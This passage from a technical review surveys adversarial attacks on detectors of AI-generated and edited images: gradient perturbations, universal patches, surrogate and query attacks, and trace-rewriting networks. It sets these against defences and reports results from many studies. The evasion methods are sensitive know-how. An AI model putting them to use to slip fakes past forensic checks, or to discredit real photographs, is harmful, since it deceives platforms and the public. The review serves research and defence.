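Carlini and Farid also showed that an attacker can skip calculating a separate change for each image, which took under a tenth of a second. They optimised one visible noise patch of 24 by 24 pixels, about 1% of the image area, using 5,000 images that they kept out of the test. Pasting this same patch onto the test fakes reduced the AUC from 0.966 to 0.085. In another attack, they changed an input of the generator StyleGAN that controls fine details such as freckles. A single setting of that input reduced the AUC from 0.99 to 0.17 without making the faces less photorealistic. This attack has no limit on pixel changes because there is no original image to stay close to.

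The average perturbation that fooled the ResNet-50 detector was highly regular and lined up with JPEG's grid of 8-by-8 blocks. The researchers suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned a difference in JPEG compression between its real and fake training images. If so, part of its weakness came from the training data, and better data might have reduced it.

Newer detectors have the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) tested four detectors that were then state of the art. One held up well against PGD attacks built on other detectors but failed against PGD run on it directly, so surviving transferred attacks is poor evidence of white-box robustness.

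### Detectors that rely on reconstruction

An attacker can also calculate gradients for reconstruction detectors, including those that have no trained classifier. These detectors rebuild the image with an autoencoder and measure how much it has changed. The autoencoder is a neural network and the usual measures of change are smooth functions, so the attacker can follow the gradient through the entire calculation.

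Jiang, Yi and colleagues tested three such detectors in *Fragile Reconstruction* (April 2026). DIRE runs the diffusion process backwards and then forwards, and trains a classifier on the pixel differences between the original image and the result. LaRE² adds noise to the compressed version of the image, measures how well the diffusion model predicts that noise, and trains a classifier on the error. AEROBLADE needs no training. It passes the image through the autoencoder, measures the difference with LPIPS (a score designed to match how different two images look to people), and applies a threshold. The team set up each detector separately for four diffusion models (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM) and tested on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per model.

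DIRE was the hardest detector to attack because its diffusion process has many steps, and the ordinary way of computing a gradient stores the result of every step, which takes an impractical amount of memory. Jiang and colleagues used a known method that recomputes the intermediate results instead of storing them. With a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of all twelve detectors fell to nearly 0%. Accuracy could fall below the 50% expected from random guessing because they attacked real images as well as fakes, reversing nearly every verdict.

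Their explanation is that the signal is too small. These detectors rely on the slight difference between an image and its reconstruction, and an invisible perturbation can change that difference by almost as much as its own size. They measured this with the ratio

ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

where φ(x) is the reconstruction feature that the detector extracts from image x. For DIRE the average ρ was about 0.9, so the attack's effect on the feature was nearly as large as the feature itself. For LaRE² it was lower.

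In August 2026 Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer published *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, which covers only detectors with no trained classifier. They tested AEROBLADE and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy to correct for plain backgrounds, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. All three treat a low error as a sign of a fake, so an attacker only has to raise the error.

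The study used two attacks. One moves the encoder's compressed version of the image as far as possible from its original value, and the other directly increases the LPIPS difference between the image and its reconstruction. Neither uses details of the individual detectors. A perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255 reduced the AUC to 0.5 or lower for most combinations of detector and autoencoder. RDD was slightly more robust than the others. The LPIPS attack was more effective but changed the image more visibly.

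Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer used only 300 generated and 100 real images, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the direction of the result is hard to doubt, because it follows from how these detectors work and agrees with the larger tests in *Fragile Reconstruction*. The attacker usually has the matching autoencoder, so keeping the detector secret gives little protection, except perhaps when the image comes from a closed commercial generator.

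One side experiment suggests a possible defence. RDD can add a second score that measures how well the diffusion model can rebuild the image's compressed version. On 100 Midjourney images, this score started out close to useless but improved as the attack grew stronger, because the perturbation moved the fakes away from anything the model could rebuild well. The gain was large against the encoder attack and much smaller against the LPIPS attack. The study did not include an attack on both scores together.

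### What rounding and compression remove

Gradient attacks produce fractional changes to pixel values, but image files store whole numbers. In the two-pixel example, the attacker had to move each pixel by more than 0.8 of a level, which rounds to one level. In the example with 150,528 values, a change of 0.0005 of a level was enough, and rounding removes it.

Carlini and Farid ran into this problem. Their attack with the smallest ℓ2 changes worked on the pixel values in memory, but saving the image as a PNG, which is lossless except for rounding to whole levels, undid it. They therefore restricted the later version to changes of a whole level, and those images still fooled the detector after being saved as PNGs or even JPEGs.

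Attackers can also include the rounding in the optimisation. Lorch and colleagues rounded the perturbation after every step so that the next step could correct for the rounding. They treat whole-number pixel values as a basic requirement for any forensic attack. A paper that reports success on unrounded images may therefore overstate the threat, but an operator can't count on rounding to stop an attacker who has allowed for it.

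JPEG compression changes more than rounding does, and light compression helps the defender slightly. When Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer compressed attacked fakes at quality 90, the average AUC of the three reconstruction detectors rose a little because the compression damaged the perturbation. With stronger compression the benefit disappeared, because the compression also removed the difference between real and fake images that the detectors measure. Blurring had a similar effect.

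An attacker who expects some processing can push the image further past the detector's threshold than necessary. Lorch and colleagues measured the change this requires for an SVM trained on SPAM features to detect rescaled images. Crossing the threshold took a root-mean-square change of 0.19 grey levels per pixel, and pushing the fake far enough to score better than 90% of real images took 0.36. Both changes are far too small to see, so an attacker can add a large safety margin.

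### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the detector to classify them correctly. Formally, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the error under the worst perturbation within the budget. This takes many attacks per training image, and the developer tests the protection only against the budgets and attack methods they included.

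Carlini and Farid doubted in 2020 that it would do much for forensics. It gives limited robustness on ordinary image classification, and they considered the detection of synthetic images a harder problem. They were largely right about reconstruction detectors. Jiang and colleagues trained DIRE and LaRE² in this way and measured accuracy on clean and attacked images:

| Detector | Generator | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
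|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% |
| DIRE | VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% |
| LaRE² | ADM | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| LaRE² | FLUX | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| LaRE² | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| LaRE² | VQDM | 75.5% | 38.5% |

DIRE lost accuracy on clean images and gained almost no robustness. The researchers attribute this to its high ρ, because a classifier cannot find a stable rule when the perturbation overwhelms the feature. LaRE² did better, and did well on FLUX images. One good result in eight is hard to generalise from, but it shows that the defence can work where the attack disturbs the feature less. AEROBLADE has no classifier to retrain, so the defence cannot be applied to it. Developers can also start from a feature extractor already trained to resist perturbations.

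Another option is to clean the image before it reaches the detector. Diffusion purification adds noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. When Jiang and colleagues tried it, accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50% in most settings. It also reduced accuracy on unattacked images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. Purification makes every image more like a diffusion model's output, which removes the difference the detectors need.

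An analyst can also search for traces of the attack itself, because altering one statistic usually disturbs another. For example, Lorch and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that attacks that repair the distribution of first digits in JPEG data leave an unusual distribution of second digits. But an attacker who knows about the extra check can add it to the attack's objective, and the analyst then has to find another trace.

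### Keeping part of the detector secret

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, proposed hiding from the attacker which features the detector uses. The analyst trains the detector on a random subset of a large feature set and keeps the choice of subset as a secret key. They assume the attacker knows the type of detector, the training data and the full feature set, but cannot query the detector. Without the key, the attacker targets a detector built on the full set.

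The paper analyses a simple case mathematically. Suppose that the features are independent and equally noisy, and let z be the number of standard deviations between the average fake's score and the decision boundary. If the secret subset carries a share η of the full set's evidence, then the detector that uses only the subset has a smaller separation:

z_r = √η · z

With z = 4 and η = 0.25, z_r is 2, so the share of fakes missed without any attack rises from about 0.003% with the full detector to 2.3% with the subset. If the attacker moves each fake 20% further than needed to reach the full detector's boundary, nearly all of them get past the full detector, but the paper's formula gives a success rate of about 68% against the subset. If the attacker stops exactly at the boundary, the rate against the subset is 50%.

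The defence works better when features depend on one another, as they normally do. The best direction for attacking the full set of features is then a poor one for attacking the subset. This wastes much of the attacker's effort, and increasing the strength of the attack helps less.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 2,000 photographs, using SVMs trained on 686 SPAM features to detect median filtering and adaptive histogram equalisation, a way of enhancing local contrast. The full detectors made no errors without attacks, but the attacks fooled them every time. When the detectors used a secret subset of 20 features, attacks on the pixels succeeded 36–55% of the time for histogram equalisation and 29–59% for median filtering, depending on the strength of the attack. These smaller detectors missed only 1.3% and 0% of unattacked edited images. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as a drop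 in the attack success rate from nearly 1 to less than 0.4, but stronger attacks succeeded more often than that.

An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the average of 50 or 100 detectors, each trained on its own random subset of the features. In tests, this worked about as well as attacking the full detector. The defence's main limitation is its threat model. An attacker who obtains the key regains full white-box access, and one who can query the detector may be able to learn about the chosen features. The method also needs a ready-made list of features to choose from, whereas a CNN learns its features during training.

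### Combining one-class and two-class classifiers

An ordinary detector is a two-class classifier, which labels every possible image either "real" or "fake". Some of the regions it labels "real" contain no real training images, and an attacker can move a fake into one of them. A one-class classifier learns a closed boundary around examples of a single class and rejects everything outside it, which makes it harder to fool in this way but less accurate. The "one-and-a-half-class" (1.5C) classifier combines a two-class classifier, a one-class classifier for real images and another for fakes, and a final one-class classifier that turns their three scores into a verdict. The aim is to make an attacker fool all of them at once.

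In 2023, Lorch and colleagues tested whether this holds for SPAM features. No white-box attack on these features existed at the time, because computing them involves rounding, which has no useful gradient. They used the true features to calculate the score and a smoothed version to calculate the gradient. On 100 rescaled patches, the attacks still succeeded almost every time. When the attacks only just crossed the final classifier's boundary, all 100 fooled the two-class classifier, but only 19 fooled the one-class classifier for real images. The final classifier still accepted the other 81.

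They traced this to three flaws in the final stage:

- **Missing normalisation.** The three scores can be on very different scales. In a test on blurred images, the scores of the one-class classifiers were almost a hundred times smaller than that of the two-class classifier, so the final stage in effect ignored them.
- **Too large an acceptance region.** The final classifier was tuned to accept as many real images as possible, and its boundary spread into areas where the first three classifiers say "fake".
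- **The wrong shape.** The region is a closed blob and is most confident at its centre. Images that the first three classifiers rate as very clearly real can therefore fall outside it, while a fake with middling scores gets the highest confidence.

The repair replaces the final stage with a simple rule that accepts an image as real only if all three normalised scores are on the correct side of a cut-off. The table gives the average change needed to fool each detector of rescaled images, in root-mean-square grey levels per pixel. Separate columns give the change needed to push a fake just past the boundary, or until it scored better than 25% or 90% of real images.

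| Detector | Just past the boundary | Better than 25% of real images | Better than 90% of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class SVM | 0.193 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| Original 1.5C classifier | 0.224 | 0.268 | 0.329 |
| Repaired 1.5C classifier | 0.264 | 0.306 | 0.476 |

The original 1.5C classifier was harder to fool than the plain SVM only when the attacker stopped at the boundary. The repaired version did better in all three columns, although the middle one is practically a tie. In the median filtering test, however, its one-class classifier for real images was only about 95% accurate, so the researchers had to loosen the combined rule to avoid rejecting real photographs. The repaired classifier was then easier to fool than the plain SVM when the safety margin was small or zero.

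For comparison, a modern CNN, EfficientNet-B0, was trained on the same patches. It was perfectly accurate on unattacked images, but a change of 0.041 grey levels was enough to fool it on rescaled images, less than a sixth of what the repaired classifier required. An operator who looked only at clean accuracy would have had no reason to avoid the CNN. The repaired classifier doesn't stop the attack, but it gives an analyst a somewhat larger disturbance to look for. A viewer would not notice even the largest change needed to fool it, 0.476 grey levels.

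### A proven limit on robustness

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* that a detector designed to prevent these failures by ignoring all small changes must lose accuracy once the changes it ignores become large compared with the difference between real and fake images.

Their theorem covers detectors that first turn an image into an internal representation, a list of numbers φ(x), and then decide from that. They call a detector (σ, α)-robust if adding random noise of size σ to φ(x) leaves its verdict unchanged with a probability of at least 1 − α, for both real and fake images. The distance between the two kinds of image is W, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance you would have to move the representations of fake images to make them match those of real ones, using the cheapest possible pairing. For Gaussian noise, the theorem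 says

AUC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2)/(1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²)/(2(1 − α)), where ψ = erf(W/(2√2·σ))

and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The function ψ limits how well anyone could tell a noisy real image from a noisy fake one. If α is 1% and the noise is half as large as W, the AUC can't exceed about 0.97. If the noise equals W the limit is 0.83, and if it is twice W the limit is 0.69. When W is much larger than the noise, the formula gives a limit above 1 and rules nothing out.

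To check the trend, Saberi and colleagues trained detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of manipulated face images, and added different amounts of noise to the internal representation during training. In both of the network architectures they used, the detectors that tolerated more noise had a lower AUC.

The limit is derived for random noise, but it also holds against an attacker who chooses the worst direction, since a detector that withstands every change of a given size also withstands random ones. A more serious restriction in practice is that the noise is added to the detector's internal representation, not to the pixels. A value of σ therefore doesn't translate into a perturbation budget such as 8/255, and two detectors with different representations can't be compared by their σ.

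The theorem also gives no value of W for any actual generator. W depends on the representation, so a developer who finds one that separates real and fake images more widely can gain robustness without losing accuracy. The argument that detection must become harder over time also depends on the assumption that better generators will reduce W whichever representation the developer chooses. That is plausible for visible content, but generators still leave traces that people cannot see, and the theorem doesn't show how quickly those traces will disappear.

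## Evasion when the attacker cannot see the detector

Most attackers don't have the detector's gradients, because a platform runs its detector on its own servers and a forensic laboratory may not tell anyone which one it uses. They can still alter a fake until it fools a surrogate detector and hope that it also fools the real one, or query the real detector repeatedly and learn from its outputs. They can also train a neural network to rewrite the image's forensic traces, resize and re-save the image, or target an earlier stage of the system. Most of the research, and most of the disagreement, concerns attacks that use surrogates.

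### Why an attack can transfer

The two-pixel detector from the previous section computed 0.6·x₁ − 0.4·x₂ − 23.2 and called an image fake if the result was above 0. Moving each pixel by one grey level, from (100, 90) to (99, 91), was enough to evade it. Suppose that this detector is only the attacker's surrogate and that the operator uses one of three others:

| Operator's detector | Original fake (100, 90) | After the attack (99, 91) | After a stronger attack (97, 93) |
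|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5·x₁ − 0.3·x₂ − 22.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| B: 0.3·x₁ − 0.1·x₂ − 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| C: 0.1·x₁ + 0.4·x₂ − 45.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The attack transfers to A. It fails against B until the attacker changes each pixel by three levels, which lowers the surrogate's score to −2.2, far below its threshold. Against C, a stronger attack only makes the fake look more suspicious, because C responds to the second pixel in the opposite way from the surrogate.

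Whether an attack transfers from the surrogate to the target depends on how similarly the two detectors respond to changes in the image, and on how strongly the attacker perturbs it. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising against several surrogates at once (an ensemble attack), or by randomly resizing the image during optimisation so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one detector.

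### Early evidence against transfer

Researchers already knew that attacks on object recognition often transfer between networks. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, tested whether the same holds for manipulation detectors. Their detectors identified either median filtering or downscaling to 80%. They used two networks, one with three convolutional layers and one with nine. The training photographs came from either RAISE, taken with three cameras, or VISION, taken with phones and tablets. The surrogate and the target differed in architecture, in training photographs, or in both.

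Barni and colleagues ran two gradient attacks at two strengths each. One was a repeated version of FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly, and the other changed a few pixels a lot. Every attack fooled its surrogate on at least 98% of images. But the attacks fooled the target on 18% of images or fewer in 26 of the 32 tests, and on fewer than 2% in 21 of those. They concluded that attacks on forensic networks generally don't transfer, so an analyst gains something by keeping the detector secret.

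The other six tests had success rates of 69–94%. Five of them used the stronger FGSM attack, which changed pixels by about 2.5 grey levels on average instead of about 0.26. This attack transferred in all four median-filtering tests. Barni and colleagues gave the attack less weight because it left visible artefacts in smooth areas.

Attacks could also transfer well in only one direction. For downscaling, the stronger attack succeeded on 69% of images when the surrogate was trained on RAISE and the target on VISION, but on only 0.2% when the datasets were swapped. The two networks had the same architecture, so they must have learned different cues from the different photographs.

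Zhao and Stamm (2021) found even less transfer in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They trained six network architectures on the same image patches, using three class definitions for each architecture. The simplest definition had two classes, "unaltered" and "manipulated". Another separated noise, blurring and median filtering, and the most detailed had a class for each of 15 combinations of edit and strength. The attacker knew everything except which definition the analyst used.

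A gradient attack fooled the network it was built on 87–98% of the time on average, depending on the class definition. It failed in all 36 combinations where the same architecture had a different definition, while an attack that used a GAN did slightly better, with average success rates of 4.5–26%.

Thirty-six zeros are more than one would expect from differences in decision boundaries alone. One possible reason is that the perturbation resembles added noise, which all of these networks had learned to flag as an edit. Crossing one network's boundary could then make the image look more edited to another, as with detector C. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the result applies less to detectors of AI-generated images, which have no class for added noise.

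### Pushing further past the threshold

In a follow-up that Barni co-wrote, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, showed that the weakness of the attacks explained much of the earlier result. Popular attack software looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so the image ends up barely past the boundary. A slightly different boundary is then enough to undo the attack. Li and colleagues made the attack continue until

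z_real − z_fake > c

where z_real and z_fake are the surrogate's raw scores for the two classes, and c is the confidence the attacker demands. An ordinary attack has c = 0.

In one experiment, PGD attacks built on VGG-16, a general image-recognition network, targeted a median-filtering detector with a different architecture. The success rate on the target rose from 5.4% at confidence 0 to 94.6% at the highest confidence, while the average change grew from about 0.1 to 1.4 grey levels. Across all the attack methods and network pairs reported for median filtering, success rose from 0–27% to 84–97%. For resizing it rose from 0–2% to 52–84%, but this took changes of around 8 grey levels, which a viewer may notice in a plain area.

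The surrogate and target learned from the same photographs in these tests, but the results still remove the main support for the claim that forensic networks naturally resist transferred attacks.

### A network that rewrites the traces

A perturbation exploits a detector's errors. An attacker can instead train a network to replace the traces that a generator leaves with traces like those of real photographs. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, built such a network for GAN images. It adds a learned correction to the image, and its training minimises

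α · (average pixel change) + (error of the detectors when told to answer "real")

where α sets the balance between image quality and success. When the attacker doesn't know the target, the second term covers an ensemble of surrogates. The aim is to produce traces that all the surrogates accept as real, in the hope that an unknown detector will accept them too. Once trained, the network processes an image of any size in one pass, with no further optimisation.

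Zhao and Stamm tested the attack on eight CNN detectors, which had to recognise images from seven GANs. When the attack had direct access to the target, its average success rate was 93.7% on faces and 91.6% on other objects. Against detectors that the attack had not trained on, the rates were 75.1% and 70.3%, with an average change of just over 2 grey levels.

The attack's success varied widely between detectors. On faces it fooled ResNet-50 on only 24% of images and MISLNet on 40%, and on objects it fooled SRNet on only 8.5%. Without the two most resistant detectors in each set, the averages rise to 89% and 88%. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the resistance, since ResNet-50 was the least accurate of the face detectors (78%).

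PGD perturbations of similar visibility transferred to only 6.5% of faces and 59.8% of objects. But the comparison favours the rewriting network, which was trained against several surrogates at once, whereas each PGD attack used one. The surrogates also appear to have been trained on the same images as the targets, so this "zero-knowledge" attacker does not know the target's architecture but benefits from its training data.

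### Detectors of AI-generated images

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues presented *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* at the security conference DIMVA in July 2026. They attacked four detectors:

- **Corvi** is a ResNet-50 without the usual early downsampling, which preserves fine detail.
- **UnivFD** adds one linear layer to CLIP, a foundation model that learned from images paired with captions.
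- **DRCT-ConvB** uses ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, and learns from real images paired with diffusion reconstructions of them.
- **DRCT-CLIP** learns in the same way but uses CLIP.

All four detectors were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The test images came from nine generators, GPT-4o, and Chameleon, a set of fakes that people had failed to distinguish from photographs. The attacker had no access to the target's internals and limited perturbations to 8/255.

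Mavali and colleagues also simulated what happens to images on social media. Medium processing reduced the image to 75% of its size and saved it as a JPEG at quality 50. Heavy processing added blur and noise, halved the size and used quality 20. An earlier version of the study breaks the results down by attack. The table averages its AUC figures over the three test sets:

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
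|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| PGD on one surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble of the other three detectors | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Diverse Input (ensemble plus random resizing) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Universal (one pattern for every image) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Queries to the target | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the fakes tended to score lower than the real images. Mavali and colleagues attacked both kinds of image, which lowers the AUC more than attacking the fakes alone would. In the conference version, the Diverse Input attack is stronger still, with an AUC of about 0 before processing and 0.28 after heavy processing. Medium processing barely weakens this attack, probably because the attack already includes resizing. Processing weakens the others considerably. After heavy processing, the PGD attack on one surrogate lowered the detectors'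 AUC by only 0.10 more than the processing alone did.

They then tested HIVE, a commercial detector, through its free web interface. They submitted about 50 real and 50 fake images from each of two test sets, after a Diverse Input attack built on all four academic detectors. The AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, a finding the company confirmed. The share of fakes that HIVE caught fell only from 96% to 84%, while the share of real images it correctly identified fell from 99% to 52%. Most of the damage was therefore false alarms, which made the attack much more useful for discrediting real photographs than for getting fakes past HIVE.

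Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, tried to make one surrogate stand in for many detectors. They observed that detectors depend on different frequencies, so their attack randomly rescales the image's frequency components at each step and calculates the perturbation on the altered copies. It also attaches a few small classifiers to the surrogate, each interpreting its features in a different plausible way, and averages their gradients. The 2026 journal version covers 17 detectors.

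With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack success rate averaged 50.5% on detectors other than the surrogate, compared with 42.1% for PGD. Many of the tests used CNNSpot, the ResNet-50 detector that Carlini and Farid attacked, as the surrogate. On ProGAN images, attacks built on CNNSpot had a success rate of 98% against a DenseNet (another CNN), but 19.8% against Spec, which analyzes the frequency spectrum, and 16.6% against UnivFD.

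Diao and colleagues' averages combine two kinds of error. The attack made UnivFD label 31.5% of real images as fake but only 1.7% of fakes as real, much like the pattern at HIVE. It made FreqNet, another frequency-based detector, label 88.4% of fakes as real and 5.8% of real images as fake. FreqNet's overall rate of 47% therefore understates the risk for an operator worried about evasion.

An attack's success rate can also be high because the detector was already weak. A CNNSpot detector trained on Stable Diffusion images caught only 1.2% of the fakes from the diffusion model ADM before any attack, and the attack then fooled it on all of those. Diao and colleagues recommend measuring robustness only on images that the detector classifies well before the attack.

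### Do shared backbones explain the change?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Detectors | Surrogate's and target's training images | Size of change, in grey levels | Success on unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barni and colleagues | 2 CNNs, for filtering and resizing | Same or different | About 0.3 or 2.5 on average | 18% or less in 26 tests, 69–94% in 6 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 CNNs, for filtering and resizing | Same | 1–2 for filtering, about 8 for resizing | 52–97% at the highest confidence |
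| Zhao and Stamm, class definitions | 6 CNNs, for three edits | Same | No fixed limit | 0% (gradient), 4.5–26% (GAN) |
| Zhao and Stamm, rewriting network | 8 CNNs, for GAN images | Apparently the same | Just over 2 on average | 70–75% |
| Mavali and colleagues | 4 detectors, CNNs and CLIP | Same | Up to 8 | AUC from 0.88 to about 0 |
| Diao and colleagues | 17 detectors of many designs | Mostly the same | Up to 8 | 50.5% on average |

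The newer attacks may change a pixel by about three times as much as Barni's stronger attack, and about thirty times as much as the weaker one. They also use better methods. Diao and colleagues found that the gradients of some detectors are close to zero around the original image, which stalls an attack that starts there. Starting from a random point nearby raised one method's average success rate from 40.4% to 58.6%. The repeated FGSM attacks in the older studies had no random start, so near-zero gradients may have weakened them too.

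Another possible explanation is that many current detectors add a small classifier (the head) to the same pre-trained network (the backbone). Developers often leave the backbone unchanged, so an attacker who downloads it lacks only the head.

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tested how much this gives away. Their attacker knows the backbone but not the head. The attacker trains a small head of their own, which places the features of real images near one point, t_real, and those of fakes near another, t_fake. PGD then looks for the perturbation that maximises

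‖v − t_fake‖ − ‖v − t_real‖

where v is the position of the altered fake. This moves the fake away from the other fakes and towards the real images.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack fooled a CLIP detector on 100% of the images it had classified correctly, a detector built on the vision network Swin on 99%, and one built on DINOv2 on 56%. With full white-box access, the rates were 100%, 100% and 62%. Keeping the head secret therefore protected these detectors very little. Changing the number of layers in the CLIP detector's head made almost no difference to the attack, and 100 real and 100 fake images were enough to train the attacker's own head.

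Training data mattered more. When the attacker's training images came from different sources than the detector's, the attack's success rate against the CLIP detector fell to 85%. It fell to 70% when the attacker also didn't know how the developer had blurred, cropped or compressed the training images.

Musso and colleagues also attacked detectors with a different backbone from the surrogate's. Attacks built on CLIP fooled the Swin detector, and vice versa, about 56% of the time. Attacks built on either of them fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8–10% of the time, while attacks built on DINOv2 fooled the other two about 30% of the time. Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to training that makes it represent the structure of objects. But PGD reached only 62% on DINOv2 even with full access, which could also mean that PGD works badly on DINOv2 and that a better attack would succeed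 more often.

Mavali's results partly fit the shared-backbone explanation. PGD built on DRCT-CLIP reduced UnivFD's AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from 0.96 to 0.16, while PGD built on either CNN left it at about 0.76. However, PGD built on Corvi reduced DRCT-ConvB's AUC from 0.99 to 0.01, although Corvi uses ResNet-50 and DRCT-ConvB uses ConvNeXt. PGD built on DRCT-ConvB barely worked against Corvi. Diao's 98% from CNNSpot to DenseNet also crosses architectures. Diao et al. found that these two detectors are sensitive to very similar frequencies, much as detector A and the surrogate agree in the two-pixel example.

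A shared backbone is enough for attacks to transfer strongly between detectors, but it is not required. It explains why the same attacks fool different detectors built on CLIP, and it is a practical weakness because CLIP is public. Larger budgets, better attack methods and shared training images account for much of the remaining transfer. No study has varied all four factors separately, so their relative contributions are unknown. An operator who wants to benefit from secrecy should at least avoid combining a popular public backbone with a popular public training set.

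### Queries, ordinary processing and the face finder

An attacker who can query the detector can estimate its gradient without a surrogate. If the detector returns a numerical score f, the attacker adds a small random pattern uᵢ to the image, subtracts the same pattern from another copy, and compares the scores. Over n patterns of size σ, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

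Estimating the gradient this way takes many queries because an image has so many pixels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 50 random patterns take 100 queries and give a direction whose correlation with the true gradient is only about 0.02. More structured patterns give a better estimate. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, a query attack limited to 500 queries per image was the weakest of the five attacks, although it also changed the images least. They attributed its weakness partly to the query limit.

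Queries also leave evidence. An operator can log them, limit their number, or return a verdict without a score. In a surrogate attack, the operator sees nothing until the final image arrives.

Some methods need neither a surrogate nor queries. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* describes copying the original background pixels back around the repainted area after inpainting, which removes the generator's trace from the background. This reduced the accuracy of one frequency-based detector from 0.942 to 0.554, and that of two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine, to about 0.55. The detectors mostly classified the images as real, so an operator who checked only whether flagged images were fake would miss these errors.

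Across 16 detectors, those that had been best at detecting inpainting lost the most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The copying is a single simple operation, and a photo editor might do it just to keep the untouched part of a picture sharp.

Face forgery detectors usually crop the face before classifying it. *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (Cao and Gong, 2021) found that a little random noise can make the face-finding step fail.

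### Defences against transferred attacks

Mavali and colleagues tried replacing the CLIP backbone in UnivFD with RobustCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the original. This fine-tuning was unrelated to forensics, and they only had to retrain UnivFD's linear layer.

Under the Diverse Input attack, the AUC rose from 0 to 0.757 with the more strongly protected of two versions, and to 0.69 with the other. On unattacked images, it fell from 0.914 to 0.844 and 0.884 respectively. After the attack and medium processing, both versions scored about 0.78, against 0.07 for the original. These are the largest gains among the defences discussed here, but the attack used ordinary surrogates. RobustCLIP is also public, and Musso's results suggest that an attacker who used it as the surrogate's backbone would do better.

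Adversarial training on the forensic data itself worked much worse. Diao and colleagues tried two standard versions of it on CNNSpot and UnivFD. CNNSpot fell to 50–55% accuracy on clean images, close to guessing. One version of UnivFD kept 95.5% accuracy on clean ProGAN images but had 0% under attack. They attribute these failures to the detectors first learning brittle, low-level artefacts, which collapse as soon as attacked images are added to the training. If so, RobustCLIP may help because its features were already stable before the detector was trained to recognise fakes.

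Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, tested seven recent detectors, using the developers' published weights, against an attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker adjusts the generator until its images fool surrogate classifiers, rather than adding noise to a finished fake. The best detector, D³, reached 81.9% accuracy and the others 49–66%. NPR, one of the seven, fell from 95.2% on a standard test set to 54.8% on these images.

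The attack may not have caused the whole drop, because the earlier figures came from different images. D³ scored 80.8% on a related set of fakes used to control for content and image quality, slightly worse than on the attacked set. At least for D³, the images seem to be hard mainly because they are unfamiliar.

The proposed defence changes the detector in three ways. It analyses the noise left after the scene is removed, learns from images with shuffled and rotated patches so that it can't rely on content, and measures four statistics of the frequency components instead of one or two. The fourth, kurtosis, describes how often extreme values occur. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that current attacks leave kurtosis largely unchanged.

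With all three changes, D³ rose to 97.15%. Among the five weakest detectors in the original attack study, the one whose true positive rate had dropped most, by 88.35%, now lost 9.8%, and the one whose rate had dropped least, by 34.05%, now lost 23.3%. The evaluation left out attacks that add noise, including those in the *RAID* (2025) test set. An attacker who knows about the kurtosis check could also make the generator match it, just as attackers can adapt to adversarial training.

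### Telling an attack from ordinary degradation

When an assessor has the original images, the best approach is to run three versions through the detector: the originals, the originals after the processing that the suspect images went through, and the suspect images themselves. If the detector does worse on the suspect images than on the processed originals, that is evidence of an attack. In Mavali's tests, medium processing alone left an average AUC of 0.80, while a Diverse Input attack followed by the same processing left 0.09. Another useful control is to add random noise of the same size as the suspected perturbation to the original. If the noise leaves the verdict unchanged but the actual difference between the original and the suspect image reverses it, somebody probably chose the direction of that difference.

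An AUC below 0.5 does not prove an attack, even though a detector that has merely lost its evidence should score about 0.5. Heavy processing alone reduced DRCT-ConvB's AUC to 0.40 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and Corvi's to 0.38 on Chameleon.

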